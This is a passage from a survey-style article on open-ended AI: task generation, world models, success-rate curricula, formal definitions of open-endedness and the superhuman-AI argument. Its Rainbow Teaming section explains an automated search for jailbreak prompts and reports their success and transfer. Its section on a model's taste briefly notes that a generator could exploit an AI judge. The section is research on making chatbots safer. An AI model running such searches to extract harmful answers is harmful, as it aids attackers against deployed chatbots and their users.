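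Versions of the system without the archive or without judgements of interest produced less varied tasks. Faldor and colleagues also extended ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of environments that are both new and solved, by including only tasks that a language model also judged interesting. This count rose for as long as they had the resources to run the system. The rise is weaker evidence than the difference in variety, which was measured without such a judge, because similar judgements were used both to choose which tasks to create and to decide which to count.

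OMNI-EPIC could still build only environments that one physics simulator supported. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting it install other simulators or write its own, so that in principle it could create any environment a computer can simulate. That would remove the limit on possible environments that POET and XLand had. It would also mean running whatever code the model writes, so secure containment would matter more than it did for obstacle courses.

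World models learn from video how scenes change and generate the next view in response to each action, without using code. Google DeepMind's first Genie model showed in early 2024 that a system could learn a controllable environment from video without any record of the actions taken (gen-ai.news, *Genie 4*, 2026). Genie 3 followed in 2025 and Genie 4 in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes photorealistic worlds that users create from text or images and can explore and change in real time. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan gained access in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

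These models are meant partly for training agents, and they could supply far more varied scenes than a programmer could build. But an agent trained in them can also learn things that are false. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Genie 4 still produces visible errors in longer sessions, even though other models run in the background to keep the world consistent. Success may also be harder to check, because a generated video has to be judged by its appearance, whereas OMNI-EPIC's code can read a robot's exact position. Faldor and colleagues tried models that judge images in 2024 and found them too inaccurate.

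### Choosing training tasks by success rate

Developers also need suitable tasks for training language models themselves. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model typically attempts each question several times and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the question.

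A simple score, the variance of the model's reward, can identify the useful questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets $p$ as how often the model sees a correct answer to learn from, and $1-p$ as how much room it has to improve. The table gives the score for a hard, a medium and an easy question.

| Success rate $p$ | Score $p(1-p)$ | Chance that eight attempts all get the same reward |
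|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 66% |

The medium question scores more than five times as high as the others. With eight attempts at each question, the model would learn nothing from two thirds of the hard and easy ones.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect this score to learning. For a small training step of size $\beta$, the expected improvement is roughly $\beta$ times the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

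$$\text{expected improvement} \lesssim \beta \, G \, p(1-p)$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the model's answers depend on its parameters. This is an upper limit. A low score rules out much improvement, but a high score does not guarantee any. The relation also disappears in the standard version of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, because it rescales the rewards in a way that cancels the variance.

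To test the idea, Foster and colleagues usually drew four times as many questions as they needed for each training step. The model tried each question eight times, and they trained it on the quarter of the questions with the highest scores. They used three training algorithms and small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Algorithm and questions | Accuracy with ordinary selection | Accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to match the ordinary best |
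|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition mathematics | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school mathematics | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, competition mathematics | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, school mathematics | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed questions | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The extra attempts lengthened a PPO step from 220 seconds to 280, so 2.5 times fewer steps means about half the training time. The gains in final accuracy are modest but consistent.

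*Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a second model to pick out useful questions without trying them all first. It points out that predicting the average success rate can mislead if the second model cannot distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones. If half of a group have a success rate of $p = 1$ and half have $p = 0$, the second model may correctly predict an average of 0.5. That gives the highest possible score, 0.25, although every question in the group scores zero. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains the second model to predict how much the rewards vary instead.

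The score also does not measure whether a question is worth learning. Guessing a coin toss has $p = 0.5$ and so gets a perfect score, and the task of arranging silverware in yet another way might get one too. The score can therefore replace POET's difficulty thresholds but not OMNI's judge. It doesn't supply new questions either. Foster and colleagues found that high-scoring questions became harder to find as training went on, and they leave a fully open-ended curriculum for language models to future work.

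### Rainbow Teaming

One way to get new questions is to search for those that a model currently handles badly. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did this for safety by searching for prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. Earlier automated methods tended to find many versions of the same attack, so *Rainbow Teaming* used MAP-Elites to find more varied attacks.

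The archive is a grid of 100 cells, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. In each round, the system picks a prompt from the archive and a different target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the chatbot answers it. Another model compares this answer with the chatbot's answer to the cell's current prompt, and the system keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. The system also discards rewritten prompts that are too similar to the original. Removing this filter raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99% but filled the archive with near copies.

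After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chatbots, and 98% worked against two other small models, Mistral and Vicuna. Versions of the method that ignored earlier prompts, or changed prompts only within their own cell, did worse. A prompt for one kind of harm could therefore serve as a stepping stone to a prompt for another.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make the Llama 2 chatbot safer. They generated 15 archives, trained the chatbot to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while the chatbot's scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one percentage point. But when they ran the search again against the retrained chatbot, the success rate reached 39%.

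A developer who tested the chatbot only on the fixed set of 300 prompts would have seen the 0.3% rate, not the 39%, and greatly overestimated the improvement. Those prompts were new to the chatbot, but the search had found them by attacking its earlier version. A new search could look for weaknesses that remained after training. Samvelyan and colleagues expect repeated rounds of search and training to help further, although they tested only one. The same search could also help an attacker, because its prompts worked against other models, on average half as often as against the original target.

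### Problems with a model's taste

A language model's judgement of interest is only a proxy for people's, and a search may learn to exploit the difference. *OMNI* warns that the judge might stop being a good guide to what is interesting if developers trained a task generator to produce tasks it rates highly. The experiments above applied less pressure than that, because they used the judge as a filter and did not train the generator on its ratings. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether the judge would remain reliable in a longer or more powerful search.

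Automated judges make mistakes even without such pressure. In a study with 50 people, OMNI-EPIC's tests of success matched human judgements 72.7% of the time. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, an automated judge rated every attack successful, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them. In their main experiments, GPT-4 agreed with people about what was unsafe almost as often as people agreed with one another (81% versus 83%). A judge's reliability depends on the question, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

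A second objection is that models trained on human writing will keep a search close to what people have already written. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The experiments used Lenia, an artificial world of smoothly moving patterns. A small language model, Gemma 3, was given a video of the current pattern and described what should evolve next, and an optimiser then adjusted the simulation to match. When the prompt included all of Gemma's earlier suggestions, it tended to repeat them, even though it had been told to be bold and creative. In a run that started from a flower, it suggested a fragment in each of the last four rounds. When the prompt included only the latest suggestion, the patterns varied more but no longer built on one another. Each run lasted only eight rounds, and Gemma 3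 is far weaker than the best models, so a better model might avoid the problem.

Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble some in its language model's training data. They searched online and found no identical ones, and they argue that familiar environments would still be useful for training. That is a fair defence of using the method to generate practice tasks, but it doesn't show that the method can keep producing novel environments indefinitely.

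FunSearch is the best counterexample. Its language model was trained on human code, yet with a million attempts and a reliable scorer, the search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which nobody had written down before. The scorer is the important difference. When a search has an independent test, a model's conventional taste wastes time but cannot make a failure count as a discovery. OMNI-EPIC has such a test only for whether a robot completes a task, and that test is imperfect. The language model still judges whether the task was worth inventing.

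## 2024: a formal definition, novel and learnable to an observer

Searches such as OMNI-EPIC depend on a language model's judgments of what is interesting, which nobody has written down as a formula. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness in terms of prediction instead. By this definition, an open-ended system keeps surprising an observer, and the observer keeps learning from it. They wanted to make precise a remark by Lisa Soros, who had earlier proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution with Stanley. Soros said that such a system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". The definition covers anything that produces a series of artifacts, including evolution, a training run or a research laboratory. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it as particularly suited to machine learning.

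### The two conditions

Suppose a system produces artifacts $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and so on. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them uses a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, to predict later ones. The loss, $\ell(t,T)$, measures how badly this model predicts a later artifact, $X_T$. If the artifacts were daily temperatures, the loss could be the squared difference between the forecast and the actual temperature. Many systems involve chance, so the definition uses the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, the average over many identical copies of the system.

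Novelty requires that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at time $t$, then for every later artifact $T$ there is an even later artifact $T'$ that is harder for the observer to predict.

Learnability requires that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

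Learnability means that an observer predicts artifact $T$ better after seeing more of the history before it. A system is open-ended to an observer if it is both novel and learnable to that observer.

The two conditions are compatible because novelty concerns an observer whose knowledge stays fixed, while learnability concerns one who keeps learning. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads a research laboratory's papers in order. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and modern particle physics harder still. But each becomes easier to predict for a student who has read the work that came before it.

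Learnability is very strict as written. Every additional artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single irrelevant paper would disqualify the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues call a weaker version more practical. It allows the loss to stay the same or rise as the observer sees more, provided that the probability of this is below some small number $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta$$

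They also restate the definition in terms of compression, which means describing something in as few bits as possible. Novelty means that later artifacts take more and more bits to describe, and learnability means that an observer who knows more of the history needs fewer bits. They conjecture that the two versions of the definition are equivalent under suitable conditions.

### Two televisions and three observers

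Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television showing random noise to explain why novelty needs a careful definition. The screen shows a new picture many times a second, yet nobody would call it creative. The noise is learnable at first, because an observer can learn the dots' average brightness and how much it varies. After that, nothing remains to learn, and no later picture is harder to predict than the others.

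Suppose the brightness of one dot varies around an unknown average with a variance of 1, and the observer forecasts it with the average of the $t$ pictures seen so far. The expected squared error is then $1 + 1/t$, which falls from 1.1 after 10 pictures to 1.01 after 100, so the observer is learning. But after 10 pictures, the expected error is 1.1 for both the next picture and the millionth. The noise therefore fails the novelty condition from the start, whereas Hughes and colleagues suggest that it fails only once the observer has finished learning.

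In the second example from Hughes and colleagues, someone keeps switching a television to an arbitrary new channel. Each switch can surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no clue to the next one, so the system is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues count it as novel, but strictly it is novel only if the channels become ever harder to predict. An observer with frozen knowledge would, on average, predict any channel drawn from the same collection equally badly.

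The third example changes the observer and keeps the system the same. A machine designs one aircraft after another:

- A mouse cannot predict the designs, but it cannot learn from them either.
- A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and learns from them.
- A superintelligent alien who knows everything about aircraft understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

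The machine is open-ended only to the student.

### A random walk also meets both conditions

The definition excludes both televisions, but it includes other systems that produce nothing of interest. The following test is original to this reference. A marker starts at 0 on a line and moves 1 to the right or 1 to the left at each step, depending on a fair coin flip. The artifacts are the marker's positions, and the loss is the squared error of the observer's forecast.

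Left and right are equally likely, so the best forecast of any later position is the current one. The forecast made at step $t$ for step $T$ misses by the sum of the $T-t$ moves in between. Each move is $+1$ or $-1$, so its square is 1. When one squares the sum, the products of different moves average out to zero, because the coin tosses are independent. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T-t$$

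| Last step the observer has seen | Expected loss for step 20 | For step 30 | For step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Step 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The walk is novel because the loss grows without limit along each row, and learnable because the loss decreases down each column. Both conditions hold exactly for all times, and the walk even satisfies the strict version of learnability that a real laboratory would not meet. The marker is therefore open-ended under the definition, although it only moves back and forth at random.

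The compression version gives the same result. An observer at step 10 needs about 2.7 bits on average to describe the position at step 20 and about 3.2 bits for step 30. At step 15, the observer needs only about 2.2 bits to describe the position at step 20.

Both conditions hold even for a quantity that tends to return to its average instead of wandering far, such as the temperature on a given day compared with the norm for the season. If each day's deviation is half the previous day's plus a random disturbance, and the deviations have a variance of 1, then the expected squared error is 0.75 for tomorrow, 0.94 for the day after and 0.98 for the day after that, rising towards 1 without ever reaching it. This satisfies the novelty condition because the definition requires the loss to rise but sets no minimum for the rise.

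Hughes and colleagues offer two replies to problems of this kind. In the main text, they let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the loss. An observer who scored forecasts of the marker's moves instead of its positions would find no novelty, because every coin toss is equally unpredictable. But the observer must choose the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and call any system open-ended. An investor has good reason to care about the level of a share price and might choose a loss based on it. If the price then followed a random walk, the investor would have to call the price open-ended.

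The other reply, in an appendix, concerns aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty due to chance that no amount of learning can remove. Hughes and colleagues write that, in principle, taking the expectation "collapses" this uncertainty. That works for the noisy television, where chance adds the same amount to every loss, but not for the random walk, where chance adds more the further ahead the artifact is. They add that in practice it may help to subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss. If the observer subtracts the effect of all the remaining coin tosses, $T-t$, the random walk's loss becomes zero everywhere and the walk is no longer open-ended. But if the observer subtracts only the uncertainty of a single toss, which is 1, the remaining loss is $T-t-1$ and the walk still counts as open-ended.

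Subtracting chance may also exclude too much. Evolution depends on random mutations, and nobody could learn enough to predict exactly which species will exist in a million years. An observer who knew all the relevant laws and could compute their consequences would attribute whatever it could not predict to chance and, after subtracting that, would find no novelty in evolution. Evolution surprises people partly because they cannot do these computations.

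Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into a measure of information. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It leaves out whatever remains unpredictable to that observer. A researcher can estimate it roughly by training a model on the data and measuring the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Photographs of animals have high epiplexity because a model can learn a great deal from them. Shuffling the pixels makes the images even harder to predict but leaves almost nothing to learn.

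On this measure, a random walk should score low. A model would soon learn that each position is one step from the last, and its loss would then stop falling. By contrast, the simple rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, produce objects that move and collide in regular ways. An observer who cannot simulate the whole grid can still learn how these objects behave. Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to help choose training data, not to define open-endedness, and they stress that it does not show whether the structure is useful for a particular task. But a definition that required artifacts to keep supplying new structure of this kind would exclude the random walk.

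### How the observer affects the verdict

Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, because AI researchers want artifacts that people value. But they allow any observer, so that the definition can also cover systems that people cannot fully understand and biological evolution, which began long before people existed. An AI system can also be its own observer. For example, a program that learns a game by playing against itself encounters its own new strategies and learns from them.

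Whether a Go program is novel and learnable depends on what the observer already knows. A new program's strategy would never surprise an oracle that already plays perfectly. An expert may find a strong program both surprising and instructive. An average player is surprised earlier in the program's training, but at some point can no longer learn from its moves. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only as long as its observers can learn from it.

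The observer's memory also limits open-endedness. Suppose a person reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. The articles keep getting harder to predict, and earlier ones help with later ones, so the sequence can seem open-ended until the reader eventually starts to forget. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, so more reading no longer guarantees better prediction. A narrow subject is also a limit, since a person could read every article on elliptic curve cryptography and would then find nothing new in them.

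Observers also have limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however long the observer watches. The finite version lets the definition apply to real training runs, but it weakens the term, because a system that is open-ended for a week may be no different from an ordinary training run that has not finished.

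For a fixed observer, the definition is objective, since anyone can check how well that observer predicts the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues suggest three ways to measure open-endedness:

- ask people how novel and learnable the artifacts are
- ask a language model to judge them
- train a model on the artifacts as they appear and record its prediction errors

They also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree on whether a system is open-ended. They should agree if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so this offers little help in settling a disagreement between actual observers.

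### Verdicts on AlphaGo, AdA, POET and foundation models

Hughes and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of system, with people as the main observers. Three are described above. The fourth is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

| System | Artifacts | Novel? | Learnable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | successive versions of its strategy | Yes: it wins with moves that professionals would rarely play | Yes: people do better against it after studying its play | open-ended, but only in Go |
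| AdA | successive versions of the agent | Yes: it gains abilities on tasks outside its training | Yes: the choice of training tasks gives its skills an understandable order | open-ended for about a month |
| POET | pairs of walkers and courses | Yes: mutation produces unpredictable courses | Yes: each mutation is small, so a course resembles its ancestors | open-ended until walkers can solve every possible course |
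| Foundation model trained on fixed data | its outputs | No: an observer can eventually model the data | Yes: the model itself learned the data | not open-ended |

These judgments are based on argument, not on measured prediction errors. There is good evidence that people became better players by learning from AlphaGo's play, but it doesn't show that they became better at predicting each later version. Go also has a finite number of positions, so a best strategy exists. A program that reached it would have nothing more to discover, so AlphaGo is at most finitely open-ended.

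Another limit of the definition, which Hughes and colleagues accept, is that a system can be novel and learnable while leaving large parts of a problem unexplored. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is an example. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of it and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

They predict that AdA would "almost certainly" stop producing anything novel if given ten times as much computation, because they take the results of Bauer and colleagues to suggest that its novelty was starting to level off.

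The argument about POET has a more basic weakness, because it also applies to a random walk. A random walk is unpredictable because its changes are random, and learnable because each change is small. POET does more than a random walk, since it filters its courses by difficulty and trains walkers to cross them, but the argument doesn't depend on either. By the same reasoning, a program that changed courses at random and trained no walkers would also be open-ended.

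POET may also fail the strict learnability condition. It maintains many separate lines of courses, and seeing one more course with wide gaps may not help an observer predict a course with high stumps. The weaker, probabilistic version could allow for this, but someone would have to choose $\delta$ and measure the observer's losses.

Under this definition, a foundation model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, for the same reason that the noisy television is not. Its outputs come from a fixed distribution, so an observer who learns that distribution will find later outputs no harder to predict than earlier ones. The model may still seem open-ended to a person, because no one can remember everything in its training data. Hughes and colleagues expect this impression to disappear in narrower areas, such as planning, where the limits of the models they discuss are easier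 to see.

They also recognise two exceptions. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from conversations with earlier models, so the distribution changes over time. A model's output also depends on its context (its input text), so if a program keeps adding checked results to that context, the next output no longer comes from the same distribution. FunSearch does this by showing the language model its best programs so far. The verdict therefore applies to a foundation model on its own, but a larger system containing it may be open-ended.

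### Definitions based on novelty or recombination

An earlier definition requires only novelty. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues complained that many papers used the term "open-ended learning" but few defined it. Those that did often combined it with other properties, such as autonomy or the ability to form abstractions. Sigaud and colleagues looked for the one property that distinguishes open-endedness. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which the process generates something new to that observer.

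An open-ended process must therefore generate infinitely many different things. If it has produced $N$ different things by some time, the definition guarantees a new one later, and the same argument then applies to $N+1$. This means a machine with a finite number of possible outputs cannot be open-ended.

The definition is easy to satisfy, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples include an agent whose goal is to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on, and a robot that aims for a slightly higher speed each time but never exceeds a fixed maximum. They suggest that more demanding observers could insist on goals that are substantially or interestingly new. Alternatively, the process could generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals, although the new kinds might also be trivial.

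The 2024 definition judges novelty by prediction, so it excludes counting: once an observer has understood the rule, it can predict every later number without error. It also excludes the noisy television, which the earlier definition would count as open-ended if the observer treated every different picture as new. Neither definition excludes the random walk, because the marker almost certainly keeps setting new record distances from its starting point and so keeps reaching positions the observer has never seen.

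Both definitions also make claims about an infinite future, so, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, one would have to wait forever to be sure that an agent qualifies. They suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. The process is open-ended if the curve keeps growing without limit, even logarithmically, but not if it approaches a fixed number. These cases can be very hard to tell apart in a run of limited length. A logarithmic curve rises as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 1 million and 2 million, so on most plots it eventually looks flat. Enhanced POET's count of new courses was still rising after 60,000 rounds, but that doesn't guarantee it would have continued to rise.

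*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) instead defines open-endedness by what a system can build. The system has a minimal set $P$ of basic elements, such as comparing two things or retrieving a memory, and a set $C$ of ways to combine them, such as doing one after another or repeating one. The closure, $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$, is everything these combinations can produce. A system is open-ended if it can search this closure and generate an unbounded range of solutions across different worlds. Momennejad and Raileanu object that systems such as POET and Voyager reuse whole skills but do not break them down into parts that would also work elsewhere.

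Under this approach, some discoveries matter more than others because they add elements that make many new combinations possible. But an infinite closure is easy to obtain, since ten digits and the rule "write another digit" generate every whole number. The definition therefore depends mainly on the requirement that solutions work across different worlds, and someone still has to decide which worlds count as different. Meeting the definition also shows only that a system can produce something new, not that it will.

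*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), which presents a theory of biological agency, uses a stricter definition. It calls systems open-ended only if they reconstruct their own space of possibilities instead of exploring a fixed one. POET and AdA would not qualify, because their designers fixed that space.

### The bit-equivalent: does the system get better?

Of these definitions, only the compositional one refers to ability. Sigaud and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their own definition, since an agent could face new goals forever without getting better at reaching them. Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University make the same objection to the 2024 definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, arguing that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance.

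Their alternative applies to bandits, a simple kind of learning problem that takes its name from slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, or arm, and receives a reward. The average reward for each action depends on unknown facts about the environment, which they call $\theta$. The agent's choices do not change the environment. Zhu and Van Roy ask how much an agent has to know about $\theta$ to earn a given reward, and call this amount the bit-equivalent:

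$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$$

Here $A$ is the chosen action and $\bar{r}_\theta(A)$ is its average reward. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice of action depends on facts about the environment. The formula gives the smallest mutual information among all ways of choosing an action that earn at least $\rho$ on average.

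Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of eight doors. An agent that picks a door at random earns 1/8 on average and needs no information, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent has to know which door is right. That takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of remaining doors are enough to identify it.

Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards that require more and more information. Specifically, the average bit-equivalent of the agent's rewards up to time $T$ must grow at least in proportion to $T$. The eight doors example is not open-ended because no reward there requires more than three bits.

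The same argument rules out every bandit with a finite number of arms. With $N$ arms, $\log_2 N$ bits are enough to specify any of them, so no reward can require more. The agent may learn much more than that, but the rest is useless. In Zhu and Van Roy's example, an arm's reward is an exact number between 0 and 1. Trying the arm once reveals infinitely many decimal places, and so infinite information, but the agent still only needs to know which arm is best.

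Even infinitely many arms are not enough for open-endedness if the arms are unrelated. After $T$ tries, an agent has tested at most $T$ arms and knows nothing specific about the others. Specifying the best arm it has found takes at most $\log_2 T$ bits, or about 20 after a million tries. This bound grows far too slowly for the process to count as open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable" bandit. It is like an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent decides which switches to turn on, and its reward is the sum of their hidden values plus random noise. The values have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of switches are worth turning on. An agent that knew a switch's exact value, and turned it on only if that value was positive, would gain about 0.08 from it on average. Knowing the exact values of 1,000 switches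 would therefore add about 83 points per step, and there are always more switches to learn about.

Standard methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling randomly guesses every hidden value based on what the agent knows so far, then takes the action that would be best if the guesses were right. Among 1,000 untested switches, it would guess that about 159 are positive and turn them on. Their true average is −1, so the agent would lose about 159 points. With infinitely many switches, the expected loss has no limit. An agent that considers only the first $M$ switches avoids this unlimited loss, but its rewards never require more than $M$ bits.

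The solution is to start with a few switches and gradually add more. Zhu and Van Roy prove that, with a suitable schedule, this agent's average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time, and that no agent can do better than proportional growth. Their result is a simple form of the common idea that an open-ended learner should keep expanding what it tries to learn. But someone has to supply the schedule, and Zhu and Van Roy note that this could make the method fragile in practice. All the systems discussed above also have environments that change over time or respond to the agent's actions, which Zhu and Van Roy leave for future work.

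The insatiable bandit has the same weakness as the random walk, although it does require growing knowledge. Each switch is like all the others, and learning about one does not make a new kind of action possible. Banzhaf and colleagues would classify the next switch as variation, not innovation. Growing knowledge also does not always bring a noticeable gain in ability. In another version of the bandit, which Zhu and Van Roy prove is open-ended too, the reward is either 0 or 1, and a higher sum makes a 1 more likely. But raising the sum from 5 to 10 increases the chance of a 1 only from 99.3% to 99.995%.

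Their definition also assumes the reward is already given, so it is useful for asking whether an agent can keep improving at something people have specified. It is less suited to evolution or Picbreeder, which had no single reward.

### TerraLingua: more novelty, less accumulation

An experiment with language-model agents suggests that novelty and accumulation don't always occur together. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares. Each run starts with 20 agents, which must find food, can reproduce, and live for at most 100 time steps. They can also leave short texts in the world, which others can read, change or destroy. Because the language model inside the agents never changes, a culture can grow only through what the agents write down.

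The researchers used other language models to study the texts without influencing the agents. One model scored each text's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier texts in the run. Another identified which earlier texts had influenced each text. The researchers used these links to calculate the depth of each lineage, which is the length of its longest chain of texts that built on one another. In one chain, greetings and offers to collaborate led to a protocol for sharing energy and then to a detailed plan. A separate formula measured complexity from features such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

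The researchers ran each version of the world five times. In the main version, food was scarce. In others, the agents had plenty of food and a longer memory, lost energy for each text, were told to be creative, or couldn't see existing texts. The table gives averages, and "highly novel" means a score above 4.2.

| Version | Highly novel texts | Greatest lineage depth | Complexity | Length of run (steps) |
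|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 | 1,671 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 | 419 |
| Texts cost energy | 0.98% | not stated | 0.60 | not stated |
| Told to be creative | 0.19% | not stated | 0.73 | 108 |
| Existing texts invisible | 0.12% | not stated, but shallow | 0.60 | 2,251 |

The two versions with the most novelty produced less complex texts than the main version, and the longest lineages were also shorter where food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* concludes that establishing open-endedness requires lasting artifacts, deep lineages and rising complexity as well as novelty.

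Lineage depth may have differed simply because runs with plentiful food lasted only a quarter as long, which gave the agents less time to build on earlier texts. Relative to run length, their lineages were deeper, at about one level for every four steps, compared with one for every ten in the main version. The plentiful-food version also changed memory, so it is unclear which change mattered.

Short runs may also raise the share of novel texts, because almost anything is new when few texts exist. A note written at the start of a run, "Hello, I'm alive!", received the maximum score of 5. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because the agents told to be creative had the shortest runs and produced few highly novel texts.

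*TerraLingua* does not test the 2024 definition directly. Its novelty score measures how different a text seems from earlier ones, not how badly an observer would have predicted it, and the researchers did not measure learnability. Hughes and colleagues already agree that novelty is not enough, but neither of their conditions requires later artifacts to build on earlier ones. *TerraLingua* offers a way to check whether they do, by measuring lineage depth. However, a random walk's lineage also grows by one at every step, because each position comes from the one before. Lineage depth is therefore informative only when researchers can also show that the later artifacts do something the earlier ones could not.

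## From 2024: the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues developed their definition to support the claim in their paper's title, that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence. They use that term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They give two arguments. The conceptual argument is that superhuman AI is open-ended by its nature. The engineering argument is that models trained on existing data will stop improving before they surpass people, so a superhuman system must generate its own experience. Either conclusion could be true without the other. For example, training on existing data might produce an AI that never stops inventing, and an AI might surpass people by learning from its own experience but then stop inventing.

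### The conceptual argument

Hughes and colleagues put the conceptual argument in two sentences, which leave some steps unstated. In full, it might run as follows:

1. Superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. Accumulating knowledge and technology is one of the tasks at which superhuman AI must surpass people (unstated).
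4. Nothing can surpass people at this task without open-ended invention of its own (unstated).
5. Superhuman AI must therefore be open-ended.

The third step does not follow from the definition of superhuman AI, because a wide range of tasks need not include invention. Suppose developers combine programs that each beat every person at one of 10,000 existing tasks, and then never change them. The result would be superhuman, but by the reasoning that Hughes and colleagues apply to foundation models, it would not be open-ended. They accept that an AI-generating algorithm could stop inventing once it reached its goal, and that goal might be to beat the best human at 10,000 tasks.

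The argument also shifts between individuals and societies. Superhuman AI has to outperform any one human, but sustained invention comes mainly from societies, since one person can invent for only a few decades. An AI that outdid every living inventor for a century and then ran out of ideas would have been superhuman for that century, but only finitely open-ended.

The best defense of the claim is that an AI that stopped inventing would eventually cease to be superhuman. People learn from the machines they use, as Go players did from AlphaGo, and they keep creating new kinds of task. This is a good argument, but it shows only that an AI must keep inventing to remain superhuman, not to become superhuman. An unchanging system might also stay ahead for decades.

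The reply also assumes that there is always something more worth discovering. This is false in Go, where nobody could overtake a perfect player. Science and technology may have no such limit, but that would be a fact about the world and does not follow from the meaning of "superhuman".

Even if superhuman AI must keep inventing, that would establish only novelty. The definition also requires learnability, which none of the five steps establishes. If the observers are people, a more capable AI may even be less likely to meet this requirement, because its artifacts may become too complex for people to learn from. Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman AI with a better memory might still judge itself to be open-ended after people no longer did.

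Hughes and colleagues base their claim that superhuman AI must be learnable on a separate premise about what people should want. They argue that superhuman AI will be useful and safe only if people can understand its discoveries, and that developers should not build an open-ended system that its human observers can no longer understand. This is a good reason to make superhuman AI learnable, but it is not evidence that it will be.

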